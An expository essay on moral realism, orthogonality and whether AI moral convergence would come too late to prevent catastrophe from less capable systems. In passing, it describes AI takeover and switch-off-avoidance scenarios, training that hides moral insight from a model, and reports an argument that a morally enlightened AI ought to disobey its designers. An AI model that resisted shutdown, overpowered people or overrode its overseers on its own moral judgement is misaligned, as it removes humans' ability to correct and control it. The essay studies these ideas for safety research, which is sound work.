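# Whether moral convergence would arrive too late to protect humanity from less capable AI

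## Moral realism and the argument that safety work matters only if it is false

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. On a realist view, torturing a prisoner for amusement would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Anti-realists deny that any moral claim is true in this way. The dispute is ancient and unresolved, but in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 62% favoured realism and 26% anti-realism.

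The dispute over moral realism became practical when people began to ask what a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human, would do. If moral truths exist, such a machine might discover them much as it might discover new theorems, and then act on them. Some people conclude that AI safety work, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, matters mainly if moral realism is false. The timing objection to this argument is that AI could do irreversible harm before any system discovered moral truths and acted on them. The argument also depends on premises other than moral realism.

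### From moral truth to moral behaviour

Moral realism alone doesn't imply anything about how a machine will behave. A machine might know that an act is wrong and not care. Moral internalists and externalists disagree about whether any mind could be like that. Internalists hold that sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily brings some motivation not to do it, so anyone who sincerely thinks it wrong to keep a lost wallet must feel at least a slight pull towards handing it in. Externalists think a person could sincerely make the same judgement and feel no pull at all.

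The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If the thesis is right, a machine could outdo every human scientist and still want nothing except more paperclips. Moral convergence is the rival hypothesis that sufficiently capable minds would come to know the moral truth and act on it, whatever goals they began with. If this hypothesis is right, software built to maximise a lender's profits would, at some level of capability, recognise that ruining borrowers is wrong and stop doing it, though nobody had trained it to. A "realist world" is a possible world in which moral realism is true and moral convergence happens at some level of capability.

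Moral realism alone does not guarantee convergence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that convergence also requires that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what the objective morality is (he calls this moral cognitivism), and that this knowledge compels the agent to act accordingly. He calls realism and these two conditions together "the Moral Realism Tall Order". He notes that philosophers contest every part of it, but allows that the right combination may turn out to be true.

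The internalism in Häggström's package is much stronger than the ordinary kind. Ordinary internalism holds that people have some motivation to do what they judge right, but they may still have a stronger motivation to do wrong. Many people who keep a lost wallet, for example, feel bad about it. Convergence requires the moral motive to reliably outweigh competing ones. The same two-part requirement also comes up for humans. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether future people will bring about a very good world, includes the conditions that people converge on the right moral view and that those who do are motivated to promote what is good.

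### The case for convergence

A disagreement between David Hume and Immanuel Kant underlies this debate. *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, sets it out in simple terms. Humeans think that beliefs should fit the world but that desires are beyond rational criticism. In their view, learning more may show you how to get what you want, but it gives you no reason to want something else. Kantians think that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so knowledge should change desires, and the desires of rational beings will converge.

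The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considered what Kant's view would imply for an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design still more intelligent ones. If a fully rational being is also fully moral, and intelligence goes along with rationality, then "a morality explosion" should accompany the intelligence explosion. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view. He also points out that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, in which case a machine could become enormously more intelligent without acquiring that kind of rationality.

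The most compact version of the case is *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It has six steps, given here in slightly different words:

1. Moral realism holds, so some moral claims are true.
2. Greater intelligence tends to cause an agent to believe more of what is true.
3. It therefore tends to make an agent's beliefs about morality truer as well.
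4. Moral beliefs constrain final goals: believing an act to be wrong is a very good reason, and a motive, for not doing it.
5. Superintelligent agents will therefore probably have final goals that fit their moral beliefs, which are probably true.
6. So superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

Step 3 rests on the idea that moral facts, if there are any, are an important part of reality, and that intelligent agents become less wrong about reality on average. This is reasonable, but an agent can become less wrong about nearly everything and still be wrong about one subject, particularly if the evidence on that subject is of an unusual kind.

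Step 4 assumes internalism. The post concedes in a footnote that a strong externalist can reject this step, and it offers two ways of supporting it. The first is that an ideally rational agent that judges something wrong thereby has a decisive reason not to adopt it as a final goal. The second is that a sufficiently rational agent that believes something wrong has a "pro tanto" motivation against it, meaning one that other motives can outweigh. Neither is quite what the argument needs. The first would easily support step 5, but it applies to ideally rational agents, and a real machine might be extremely capable and still fall well short of that ideal. The second is easier to believe of real machines, but the post admits that it doesn't guarantee moral behaviour. The likelihood of step 6 then depends on how strong the moral motive would be relative to any other motives the machine had acquired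 in training, and the argument includes no estimate of that.

A commenter on the post divided this gap in two. A machine could believe that an act is wrong under an objectively privileged system without believing that the act is wrong, just as an atheist anthropologist can believe that a religion forbids an act without thinking it wrong. Even if the machine did believe the act was wrong, it might still do it.

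The post argues against the researcher Stuart Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals. It does not dispute Eliezer Yudkowsky's weaker version, which holds that a paperclip-maximising superintelligence exists somewhere among all the minds one could design. The post's conclusion is therefore about what very intelligent minds tend to be like. This is a weaker claim than convergence as defined above, which covers sufficiently capable minds whatever their starting goals.

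A note under the post mentions a similar argument that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog made in 2023. The favourite example in this line of thought comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit imagined a man who cares equally about the quality of all his future experiences, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he suffers and minds it as anyone would. He makes no factual mistake. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that the days of the week are a human convention.

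Most people feel that something is wrong with this man's preferences. If they are right, a desire can be irrational even when it conflicts with no fact and with none of the person's other desires. Defenders of convergence generalise from this case. They argue that a mind vastly more intelligent than the best human mathematicians would surely see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and that by the same power of reasoning it would see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. They add that it shouldn't matter that moral facts can't be observed, because mathematical facts can't be observed either, and a machine able to take over the world would certainly know calculus.

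Parfit designed the Tuesday man so that more intelligence would not help him, since he has no false belief to correct and no inconsistency to notice. Parfit was arguing against the theory that rationality requires only consistent beliefs and preferences, not predicting what intelligent agents would come to want. Philosophers sometimes separate procedural rationality (weighing evidence properly, avoiding incoherence) from substantive rationality (responding correctly to the actual reasons). The Tuesday man has only procedural rationality, which looks much closer to what people usually mean by intelligence.

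Defenders of convergence answer that good reasoning does more than make existing beliefs consistent. They say it also lets people grasp truths they had no inkling of, so someone who at first saw nothing odd about ignoring Tuesdays could come to see the oddity by reflecting. That may be true, but the support for convergence then comes from this claim about reasoning. The Tuesday example makes a decent case that some goals are irrational, but it gives almost no evidence about whether intelligence corrects them.

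Sceptics also risk circular reasoning. The standard reason for expecting a machine to keep its goals is that an agent that wants paperclips will resist coming to want something else, since fewer paperclips would result. This reasoning depends on the agent judging every change by its current goal, which a Kantian denies. Häggström acknowledges "a bit of circularity" in his own defence of the standard theory of AI goals, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which would be in doubt if the Tall Order were true.

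The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya offers a recent version of the hope for convergence in *Against Coercion* (2026). She calls it "natural alignment", meaning that AI would share human values because it had discovered the same moral values. She compares morality with mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who prove a theorem correctly all reach the same result. If moral truths are real in that sense, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them. She is not certain, because she thinks nobody knows what the true values are or exactly how anyone discovers them. She also insists that a free agent can recognise what it ought to do and still do something else. On this view, step 4 of the six steps concerns what a machine *ought* to do with its moral knowledge and leaves open what it will do.

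Sekatskaya concludes that a machine that had found the true morality would be obliged to disobey its designers wherever their instructions departed from it. Chalmers had already noted that if intelligence constrains values, later systems may have better values, but humans will also find it harder to choose those values.

### The wager

Suppose someone thinks moral convergence has a fair chance of being true and has limited time to spend on AI safety. A short argument concludes that she should ignore that chance. Its core is that we should presuppose Hume's view, whether or not it is correct, "because that is where the danger lies". The Oxford University Press essay puts it this way in order to reject it. The numbered version below is a reconstruction, and its wording should not be attributed to any particular author.

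1. If moral convergence is true, advanced AI will be good by default, whatever its builders do.
2. Safety work changes little where the outcome is already good.
3. If moral convergence is false, the outcome may depend heavily on what the builders do, so safety work can change a lot.
4. People should choose the work that most improves the expected outcome.
5. So they should choose their work as if moral convergence were false.

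This wager depends on leverage, meaning how much a given piece of work improves the expected outcome if a given hypothesis is true. Leverage is easy to confuse with probability. For example, a walker expects to reach a mountain hut by evening, where she can get a hot dinner if the hut is open and nothing if it is shut. Packing food helps her a great deal if the hut is shut and hardly at all if it is open. She is therefore right to pack as if it were shut, even if she still thinks the odds are four to one that it is open.

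In symbols, let *p* be the probability that moral convergence is true, and for a piece of work *w* let *T*(*w*) be its leverage if convergence is true and *F*(*w*) its leverage if convergence is false. The expected value of the work is

*V*(*w*) = *p* × *T*(*w*) + (1 − *p*) × *F*(*w*).

Premises 1 and 2 together mean that *T*(*w*) is about zero for every *w*. The first term then drops out, leaving (1 − *p*) × *F*(*w*). Since 1 − *p* is the same for every safety project, it cannot change their ranking. Someone who is 90% confident in convergence should pick the same project as someone who is 10% confident.

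The probability *p* still matters, because the factor 1 − *p* shrinks the value of all safety work compared with other things a person might do. To someone 90% confident in convergence, any safety project is worth a tenth of what it would be worth if convergence were certainly false, and it might then do less good than distributing vaccines. On these premises, a believer in convergence should choose among safety projects as a sceptic would, but care less about safety work as a whole. People who say that safety work matters only if moral realism is false are usually relying on the second of these conclusions, and they would do better to speak of convergence. A realist who is also an externalist thinks an AI could know what is right without being motivated to do it, so her realism gives her no reason to worry less about safety.

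The calculation also shows that the wager requires a strong version of premise 2, in which safety work has almost no leverage in the realist world, not just less than in the other world. Suppose *p* = 0.9 and a project would do one unit of good if convergence is true and five if it is false. The realist world then contributes 0.9 units to the project's expected value and the other world 0.5, so ignoring the realist world would leave out most of the value.

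There are reasons to doubt the first two premises even apart from timing. Premise 1 uses the word "good" ambiguously. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper on how competition might shape AI, argues that trusting intelligent machines to be moral requires believing, among other things, that the true moral claims are good for humans when AIs apply them. A machine that followed Kant's ethics would have to avoid lying to people or killing them, but it would not necessarily care whether they flourished. The Oxford University Press essay describes a hypothetical superintelligence that works out the correct values, finds that humans do not matter, and sets them aside for a higher purpose. Some realists accept this outcome, on the grounds that nobody ought to object if the truth about morality required it. That answer saves the premise if "good" means objectively good, but not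 if it includes human survival, as most people drawn to the wager presumably assumed.

As for premise 2, the same essay suggests that safety work in a realist world might do harm. It argues that a superintelligence can be reliably friendly to humans only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals and experiences, and so only if it is a rational agent. But on Kant's view, rational agents are the ones that converge. If they converge on values with no place for humans, people who worked hard to build a friendly machine may end up worse off than if they had not tried. Each step is speculative, but the argument describes a realist world in which human choices about AI design make a large difference, and the wager depends on there being no such world.

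Sekatskaya reaches a related conclusion by arguing that natural alignment fails under forced control, because an autonomous agent will not voluntarily keep norms that others use to suppress its autonomy. If she is right and moral realism is true, some of what is now called safety work is counterproductive. But a machine that abandons a true moral norm because its makers coerced it has not converged in the sense defined above, since it does not reliably act on what it knows. Her argument may be better read as a claim that how people treat AI systems affects whether and how soon they converge. That would still count against the wager, which assumes that convergence either happens or does not, regardless of what people do.

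The wager also implies that moral realists should give up any approach to safety that draws on their realism. By contrast, Caspar Oesterheld (2018) argues in *Moral realism and AI alignment* that even non-realists should want realists to pursue alignment work inspired by moral realism, because this would bypass the philosophical disagreement and help resolve the non-philosophical ones.

None of these objections concerns when a machine becomes good. Sufficiently capable AI may well converge on moral truth, but this may still happen too late to protect humanity from less capable AI.

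### Yudkowsky's argument of 1997

An older argument related to the wager supported the opposite course. Yudkowsky is now among the best-known people warning about superintelligence, but in his youth he wanted to build it as quickly as possible. He later described his reasons in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*.

By his account, the argument of 1997 began with the question of whether life has any meaning. He did not know, but he reasoned that if it has none, every outcome has a utility of zero, and that possibility cancels out of any expected utility calculation (the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). One may therefore act as if life is known to have meaning, without knowing what the meaning is. Humans had argued about it for so long that the problem was probably too hard for them, so they needed a superintelligence to solve it. By this reasoning,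 anyone who objected that the machine would wipe out humanity was claiming either that wiping out humanity was the right thing to do, or that nothing was right, in which case it could not be wrong to build the machine.

The cancelling step is valid. If *q* is the probability that life has meaning, the expected utility of an action is *q* times its utility in that case, plus (1 − *q*) times a constant, and a constant cannot affect which action is best. Yudkowsky later remarked that the constant need not be zero, because a world in which everything had a utility of 100 would cancel just as well. His mistake was in how he understood "no meaning". He thought of rightness as something that would bind any mind that derived it, which is the strongest form of internalism, and he concluded that if no such universally compelling argument existed, all outcomes would be equally good. That does not follow,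 because people who want to go on living still have reason to care whether they live or die, even if no argument would move every possible mind to respect the difference.

*That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how, in 2000, Yudkowsky wondered whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. He recognized that respecting their wishes would not be especially right in a meaningless world, but he kept thinking about the question, partly because Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute, presumably wanted to live. People with such preferences would also have a motive to oppose his project and support a rival one that took account of them, and this conflict would hinder his project even if life did have meaning. So he began to work on a fallback morality that programmers could specify in an AI, in case superintelligences did not derive their own motives from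 pure logic.

By 2001 he called this Friendly AI and treated it as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless. He dropped a 1999 scheme for a large open-source effort to build self-modifying AI, but he still meant to start programming as soon as there was money for it. Looking back, he thought that having a fallback had made it easier to admit doubt gradually, first a 10% chance that he had been wrong and then 20%, and that this had let him keep patching the old plan when he should have stopped and thought again.

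The 1997 argument and the wager set aside opposite possibilities, in each of which one's choices are supposed to make no difference. Yudkowsky set aside the case without objective value, because he believed that no outcome there was better than any other. (Tomasik's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* criticizes a related argument, that people should assume realism because otherwise nothing matters.) The wager sets aside the case in which convergence is true, where outcomes may differ enormously in value but the good one is supposed to arrive by itself. Yudkowsky concluded that he should hurry, whereas the wager is an argument for working on safety. His fallback plan of 2001 prepared for the failure of convergence, in line with the wager, but largely kept the haste that came from expecting convergence.

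The reason for that haste bears on premise 1. Even when Yudkowsky was sure that a superintelligence would do what was right, he did not think a good future was assured. He feared that humanity would develop nanoweapons, weapons made with molecular-scale machinery, before superintelligence, and would not survive to benefit from it. So in 1997 he already thought that moral convergence could be real and still come too late, though he did not count AI among the dangers that might arrive first.

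## The objection from timing, step by step

The timing objection has the same structure as Yudkowsky's early fear about nanoweapons, except that the danger that comes first is AI itself.

### Two thresholds

The danger threshold is the lowest capability at which AI could cause a catastrophe, whether one system does it alone, many do it together, or people use AI to do it. The moral threshold is the lowest capability at which an AI both knows the relevant moral truths and reliably acts on them. The interval is the period in which AI has passed the danger threshold but not the moral threshold. If AI reaches the moral threshold first, there is no interval.

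The moral threshold is demanding because a system must both know what is right and act on that knowledge. A trading program that knows fraud is wrong but commits it whenever the profit is large enough has not reached the threshold. Neither has a program that always does what it believes is right but has badly mistaken moral beliefs.

It is not clear that humans have reached this threshold. A commenter on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post by the blogger Omnizoid, argued that if average humans were intelligent enough to see moral truths, all humans should agree about them, psychopaths included. They don't, which suggests that the threshold is above the human level. The inference isn't conclusive, since people also disagree about questions they are able to answer, often because they have a stake in the answer. But if self-interest explains the moral disagreement, humans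 still fall short, because people whose interests distort their moral judgement don't reliably act on moral truths.

Both thresholds are levels of capability, but the interval between them is a length of time. If the danger threshold is at level *D*, the moral threshold is at a higher level *M*, and capability grows at a steady rate *g*, the interval lasts (*M* − *D*) / *g*. AI could cross a wide capability gap in a month if progress were fast enough, or take decades to cross a narrow one if progress stalled partway. A pause in AI development before the danger threshold would postpone the interval without lengthening it, while a pause during the interval would lengthen it, though people might use the extra time to make it safer.

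Treating capability as a single scale is a simplification. A program could be very good at designing viruses but unable to hold a conversation, let alone reflect on ethics.

### The premises

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The danger threshold lies below the moral threshold.
2. Some of the harm that AI could do in the interval is irreversible.
3. Work done beforehand can reduce that harm.
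4. So safety work is not low-leverage in realist worlds.

Premise 1 contradicts the wager's assumption that advanced AI will be good by default if moral convergence is true. Convergence, as defined earlier, happens at some level of capability, so it implies nothing about how AI will behave below that level.

Premise 2 matters because a morally perfect superintelligence would presumably be very good at repairing damage. It could compensate the borrowers an earlier system had ruined, or cure a disease that system had helped to spread. Even an AI that had seized power might converge later and give the survivors their freedom back. But a superintelligence could not bring back the dead, and if humanity had died out, there would be nobody to compensate.

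Without premise 3, safety work could not reduce the harm done during the interval, however terrible it might be. People can reduce the harm directly, for instance by testing systems before releasing them. They might also be able to move the thresholds. Better defences against engineered viruses would raise the danger threshold, because an AI would then have to be more capable to cause a pandemic. Better training might lower the moral threshold.

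The three premises imply only that leverage in realist worlds is above zero. They would all be true if the risk of irreversible harm during the interval were one in a billion and safety work could halve it, but the wager would then be right for practical purposes. The conclusion that leverage is not low also requires that the harm be reasonably likely and the work reasonably effective.

Human misuse is a separate route to the same conclusion, because it doesn't depend on the AI's own goals. Suppose an AI does whatever its user tells it to, and a user tells it to design a pathogen. The harmful goal is then the user's, whatever goals intelligent machines tend to have. Moral knowledge would help only if it led the AI to refuse, and an AI that reliably refused to do serious wrong would be at or near the moral threshold. Misuse may also lower the danger threshold, because a person can supply what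 the AI lacks, such as a laboratory or a motive. Someone who is sure that AI will never develop bad goals of its own can therefore still accept premise 1.

### Where the objection appears

Part of the idea goes back at least to September 2000. Yudkowsky had written in an email discussion that if all ultimate goals turn out to be arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people ask, for lack of anything better to do. The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, answered that AI would pass through other phases first. It would begin as "a smart coding aid", then become as smart as a very dumb human, though perhaps one with a gift for programming, then an ordinary human, then a genius. In the early phases people would have to direct it because, like the older AI programs Eurisko and Cyc, it couldn't choose its own goals. Even near the human level, Finney thought,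 its creators would have to design how it decided what to work on.

Yudkowsky (2000) agreed that people would have to direct early AI, but added the condition that none of the phases Finney had listed "skip by too fast". Finney had also argued that a system choosing its own goals seems contradictory, since choosing requires a way of ranking the options and therefore a goal. Yudkowsky replied, "Then there's no problem, is there?" He presumably meant that an AI unable to choose its own goals would keep the ones its makers had given it.

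Finney did not make the whole objection, since he was discussing arbitrary goals rather than moral convergence and did not say that the early phases would be dangerous. But he did point out that a superintelligence will have less capable predecessors whose behaviour depends on people, which makes premise 3 plausible. Yudkowsky's condition is also relevant to premise 3, because people would have little time to direct an AI that rushed through the phases. In another message that evening, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that an AI would diverge from its human makers if there was disharmony between them. He thought that honestly helping the AI to understand was an engineering necessity, so he too expected the programmers' early conduct to affect the result.

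A comment on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* comes closer to the timing objection. The commenter described steps 2 to 4 of the six-step argument as "directional effects". More intelligence may tend to bring truer moral beliefs and better goals, but the tendency might be weak, and other factors might oppose it. The commenter granted that "in the limit" of intelligence an AI might find the moral facts and adopt them as goals, but an AI "just able to disempower humanity" could still be very far from that limit. Similarly, drivers' tendency to become more careful with age doesn't show that they are careful enough at seventeen, when they can already kill someone with a car.

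The comment concerns an AI that can overpower humanity. An AI that only helped a group of people cause a catastrophe could be much less capable, and so even further from the limit.

The timing objection counters a hope described in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*: by the time AIs have the potential to threaten people, "they might also have the decency to refrain". The paper argues against betting on this, because it depends on contestable claims about moral truth and moral motivation. But even if those claims hold for highly intelligent agents, they give no reason to expect AI to be moral by the time it is dangerous. That also requires AI to become intelligent enough to be moral no later than it becomes capable enough to be dangerous.

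The post *Implications of moral realism on AI safety*, written by a moral realist, gives the fullest version of the objection. It rejects the orthogonality thesis, at least in its usual strong form, but warns that an AI might become very intelligent without realising moral truths, "which would be very dangerous". The author suspects that a mind may need to have felt pleasure or pain to discover that moral truths exist at all. Training could also prevent this discovery. If developers train an AI towards a goal that conflicts with what is objectively good, the process will favour systems that keep the useful parts of intelligence but never reach the moral insight. For example, one component might filter out any information that pointed towards it. The author compares this to a personal habit of avoiding facts about factory farming to keep enjoying meat.

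The author therefore wants research into making computers feel, or into convincing them of moral truths without feeling, and would keep training objectives close to humans' best guess about what is right. These proposals are speculative, and nobody knows how to make a computer feel anything. But they aim to lower the moral threshold. Safety work of this kind is valuable precisely if moral convergence is true, and people who followed the wager would ignore it.

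### Two other objections

The timing objection is easy to confuse with two others. One is that AIs might know the moral truth but never come to care about it, in which case no AI would reach the moral threshold, however capable. The other is that the true morality might not favour humans, in which case humans would be no safer even if AIs reached the threshold.

Someone who raises the timing objection can accept the wager's claims that every sufficiently capable AI will know what is right and do it, and that humans will flourish as a result. The wager's conclusion still doesn't follow, because less capable AI may kill those humans before that happens.

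The timing objection partly overlaps with the first of these objections, because an AI's failure to care about what is right could be temporary. An AI that knows what is right but does not yet reliably do it is still in the interval before convergence. If it would become motivated to act on that knowledge at some higher level of capability, the problem is one of timing. If it never would, moral convergence is false, and by the wager's own reasoning, we should do safety work.

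Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* distinguishes two reasons people give for expecting a moral superintelligence, which also differ in what they imply about timing. The first is that intelligence and the ability to reason morally depend on each other. If that were so, moral reasoning should improve alongside intelligence, which would be some reason to expect a fairly low moral threshold. Dung, however, thinks this argument misconstrues the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. The second reason is that moral realism and moral internalism are both true, which implies nothing about how early an AI's moral judgements would become accurate.

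### Three orderings

The strength of the wager depends on whether AI becomes dangerous before it reaches moral convergence and, if so, on how long the gap between the two lasts.

| Ordering | What it means | Where the wager is right |
|---|---|---|
| Moral threshold first | Any AI able to cause a catastrophe already knows what is right and does it | Almost everywhere: safety work has little left to prevent |
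| Danger threshold first, short interval | AI is dangerous but not morally reliable for, say, a few months | There is little time for harm, and work that pays off only after the interval is wasted |
| Danger threshold first, long interval | AI is dangerous but not morally reliable for years or decades | Only about AI beyond the moral threshold |

A believer in convergence can keep the wager's conclusion only if they are confident that the first ordering holds, or that the interval is short and carries little risk.

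*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* offers a case for the first ordering, in which AI becomes morally reliable before it becomes dangerous. Omnizoid thinks the main way for AI to become dangerous is to become very generally intelligent in a short time, and that this intelligence would also let it discover the moral truths. This may be true of an AI that takes over the world by outthinking everyone, but it doesn't cover an AI that is dangerous because it is good at one thing and has a malicious user. Even a program that designs toxins would have to be morally reliable before anyone could do great harm with it. Omnizoid is about 85% confident in moral realism, but still gives AI about an 8% chance of ending humanity and thinks people should do far more research on the risk.

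If the first ordering is correct, though, the wager includes an important point about the downsides of AI safety work. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Steve Petersen (2016) notes that philanthropists are moving money into AI safety that would otherwise have saved people from starvation, and that excessive caution could delay a friendly superintelligence able to end famine and cancer. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, and thinks this is enough to significantly change how people allocate resources, but he also says we should "tread very carefully".

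Petersen's 30% is not the probability of the first ordering. He argues that programmers can't fully specify a complex goal, so an AI would have to learn what its goal is by making its beliefs and goals cohere. It would find no sharp line between its goals and its makers', or between its makers' goals and other people's, so it would eventually look for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this plausibly is ethical reasoning. He expects it to go well because a superintelligence would be exceptionally good at finding such coherence, but a less capable AI could do the same reasoning badly and still be capable of great harm. His argument also leaves out AIs with simple goals that they don't need to learn, which he concedes could still put humanity in serious trouble.

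The interval could be short if the two thresholds are close together or if progress between them is fast. *Implications of moral realism on AI safety* gives some support to the first possibility. Its author has the intuition that an AI much more intelligent than humans could not go on hiding moral truths from itself, but doesn't want to rely on this and calls for research.

A shorter interval leaves less time for things to go wrong, so the wager is correct on this point. With a constant yearly risk *h* of irreversible catastrophe, the total risk over *L* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*L*. If *h* were 1%, the total risk would be about 0.08% over one month and about 26% over thirty years.

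But the risk need not be constant. If the interval is short because AI is improving extremely fast, each month of it may be far more dangerous than a month of slow progress. The single month would have to be about three hundred times as dangerous as a slow month to match the risk of the thirty years. People would also have little chance to correct mistakes during a short interval, so they would have to do nearly all the useful work beforehand.

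In a long interval, people could learn from accidents and improve their methods, so they would not need to solve every problem in advance. But they would have to keep AI safe for years or decades without relying on its moral judgement. Part of the wager would still hold, because they could leave some work undone. For example, they would not need to settle the final values of the superintelligence at the end of the interval, because by hypothesis it would find the right ones itself.

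## Whether moral insight would lag behind dangerous capability

To reach the moral threshold, an AI has to know the relevant moral truths and reliably act on them, and it might manage one long before the other. Let *K* be the capability at which it would know the truths, and *R* the capability at which it would reliably act on whatever moral beliefs it had. The moral threshold *M* is the higher of the two:

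*M* = max(*K*, *R*)

An AI that knew at level 3 (*K*) that fraud is wrong, but would not reliably avoid it until level 8 (*R*), would reach *M* at level 8. The timing objection's first premise, that the danger threshold *D* lies below *M*, is therefore true if either *K* or *R* is above *D*. Refuting it requires showing that neither is above *D*. The case for early knowledge is fairly good, at least for the simplest moral truths, but the case for early reliability is much weaker.

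### Simple and difficult moral truths

Premise 1 would be hard to believe if it required a dangerous AI to be unable to work out that killing everyone is wrong, since even six-year-olds know this. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who fear such a system suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them to allow the system the first kind of thought but not the second.

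*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson making a similar point. In the usual story, an AI that wants only paperclips masters human moral philosophy to deceive people more effectively, yet never uses what it learns to question its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this could happen but denies that it is trivial.

Häggström replies to Müller and Cannon that a thought can be "accessible" to an AI in two senses: the AI may be able to consider whether a claim is true, or it may also be able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence could certainly consider every moral claim that humans can. Whether it would accept a claim depends on whether the claim is true, because greater intelligence makes false claims harder to believe. Häggström suggests that for an AI that only wants to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so it would correctly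 reject the claim that killing everyone has negative utility.

He recognises that this answer assumes such words refer to the AI's own goals, which a moral realist denies. If there are moral facts, the green cheese example supports Müller and Cannon, because greater intelligence should make it easier to see that killing everyone is wrong.

Other moral truths are much harder to know, and mistakes about some of them could cause catastrophes. Suppose an AI in charge of vaccination could release a vaccine that spreads from person to person. The vaccine would probably save ten million lives, but it has a one in a thousand chance of mutating into something far deadlier than the original disease. Although everyone agrees that the deaths would be bad, people disagree about how much risk anyone may impose on others without their consent. An AI that got this wrong could do enormous harm while meaning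 well.

An AI might also lack something it needs to grasp moral facts at all. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He supposes for the sake of argument that moral facts exist and that fully comprehending them necessarily motivates people to act on them. An agent could still be superb at planning but lack another faculty that full comprehension requires. Similarly, a chemist born without a sense of smell could predict which compounds people will find disgusting but would never find one disgusting herself.

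Bostrom was defending the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what minds are possible, so he did not need to say how likely a real AI is to lack this faculty. Omnizoid, who also blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks this is unlikely. He considers skill at finding means to ends part of general rationality. In his view, we have no more reason to expect an AI to reason well about everything except morality than about everything except black holes. This comparison would be persuasive if AI learned about morality and black holes in the same way.

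### Feedback in training

Developers can teach a model to program by giving it a task, running the program it writes, and rewarding it if the program passes certain tests. A computer can repeat this millions of times without human help. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it also works for mathematics problems with known answers. Scientific theories are harder to check, but an experiment can show that a theory is wrong. No comparable test exists for an essay on whether a doctor was right to lie to a patient. People have to judge the essay, and they often disagree.

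Several writers have discussed this problem in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that people can check by experiment or by formal methods such as proofs. He hopes that doing a lot of this work would help automate the rest, which he calls conceptual. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Difficult moral questions seem to fit that description at least as well, though neither work is about ethics.

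Systematic flaws in grading do more damage than random ones. Unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out over many grades, but training teaches the model the mistakes that graders share. For example, graders in a slave-owning society would have rewarded a model for defending slavery.

*Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* predicts that even advanced AI will be fairly weak in most areas of philosophy, with the exception of formal proofs, because philosophical skill is hard to instil through training. It also warns that if developers did train AI to be better at philosophy, the AI might become better at persuading people of false positions, and people would struggle to notice because they can't easily tell which positions are correct.

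Training might even make a model worse at ethics. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* cites Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, who thinks that AI abilities favour short, easily checked tasks even more than human abilities do, and that models are worse than people at philosophy. It also raises the possibility that heavy training on verifiable rewards erodes open-ended thinking, in which case a copy of the model saved partway through training might be a better philosopher than the finished model. The training that made AI more dangerous would then also make it less morally perceptive. This is a hypothesis, which developers could test by comparing copies saved at different stages of training.

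More hopefully, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* suggests that superintelligence might be philosophically competent by default, if whatever makes it superintelligent also lets it work out answers to philosophical questions. Developers could help by training AI systems not to give sloppy philosophical answers and by designing tests of philosophical ability.

Human history gives some support to the idea that a mind can gain moral insight as a by-product of abilities it acquired for other purposes. Omnizoid points out that evolution shaped people to reproduce, but did so by giving them general powers of reasoning, which they then used to work out moral truths. This insight can take a long time to develop, however. Europeans could build ocean-going ships centuries before most of them came to think it wrong to carry slaves in them.

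The argument from feedback gives a good reason to expect slower progress on difficult moral questions, but much less reason to expect AI to be ignorant of simple moral truths, which people often state in the text that models learn from. Slower progress also doesn't imply that moral knowledge will come later, because AI could have a head start. If a model had read every ethics textbook before it could write a working computer virus, its moral knowledge might stay ahead of its dangerous capabilities for some time.

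### Whether a dangerous AI would question its goals

The strongest argument against a lag is that an AI can't become truly dangerous without also becoming able to question its goals. Müller and Cannon support this by distinguishing two kinds of intelligence. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find means to a given goal. General intelligence resembles human intelligence and includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. They think the usual argument for existential risk confuses the two. Its premise that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on general intelligence, while its premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal relies on instrumental intelligence.

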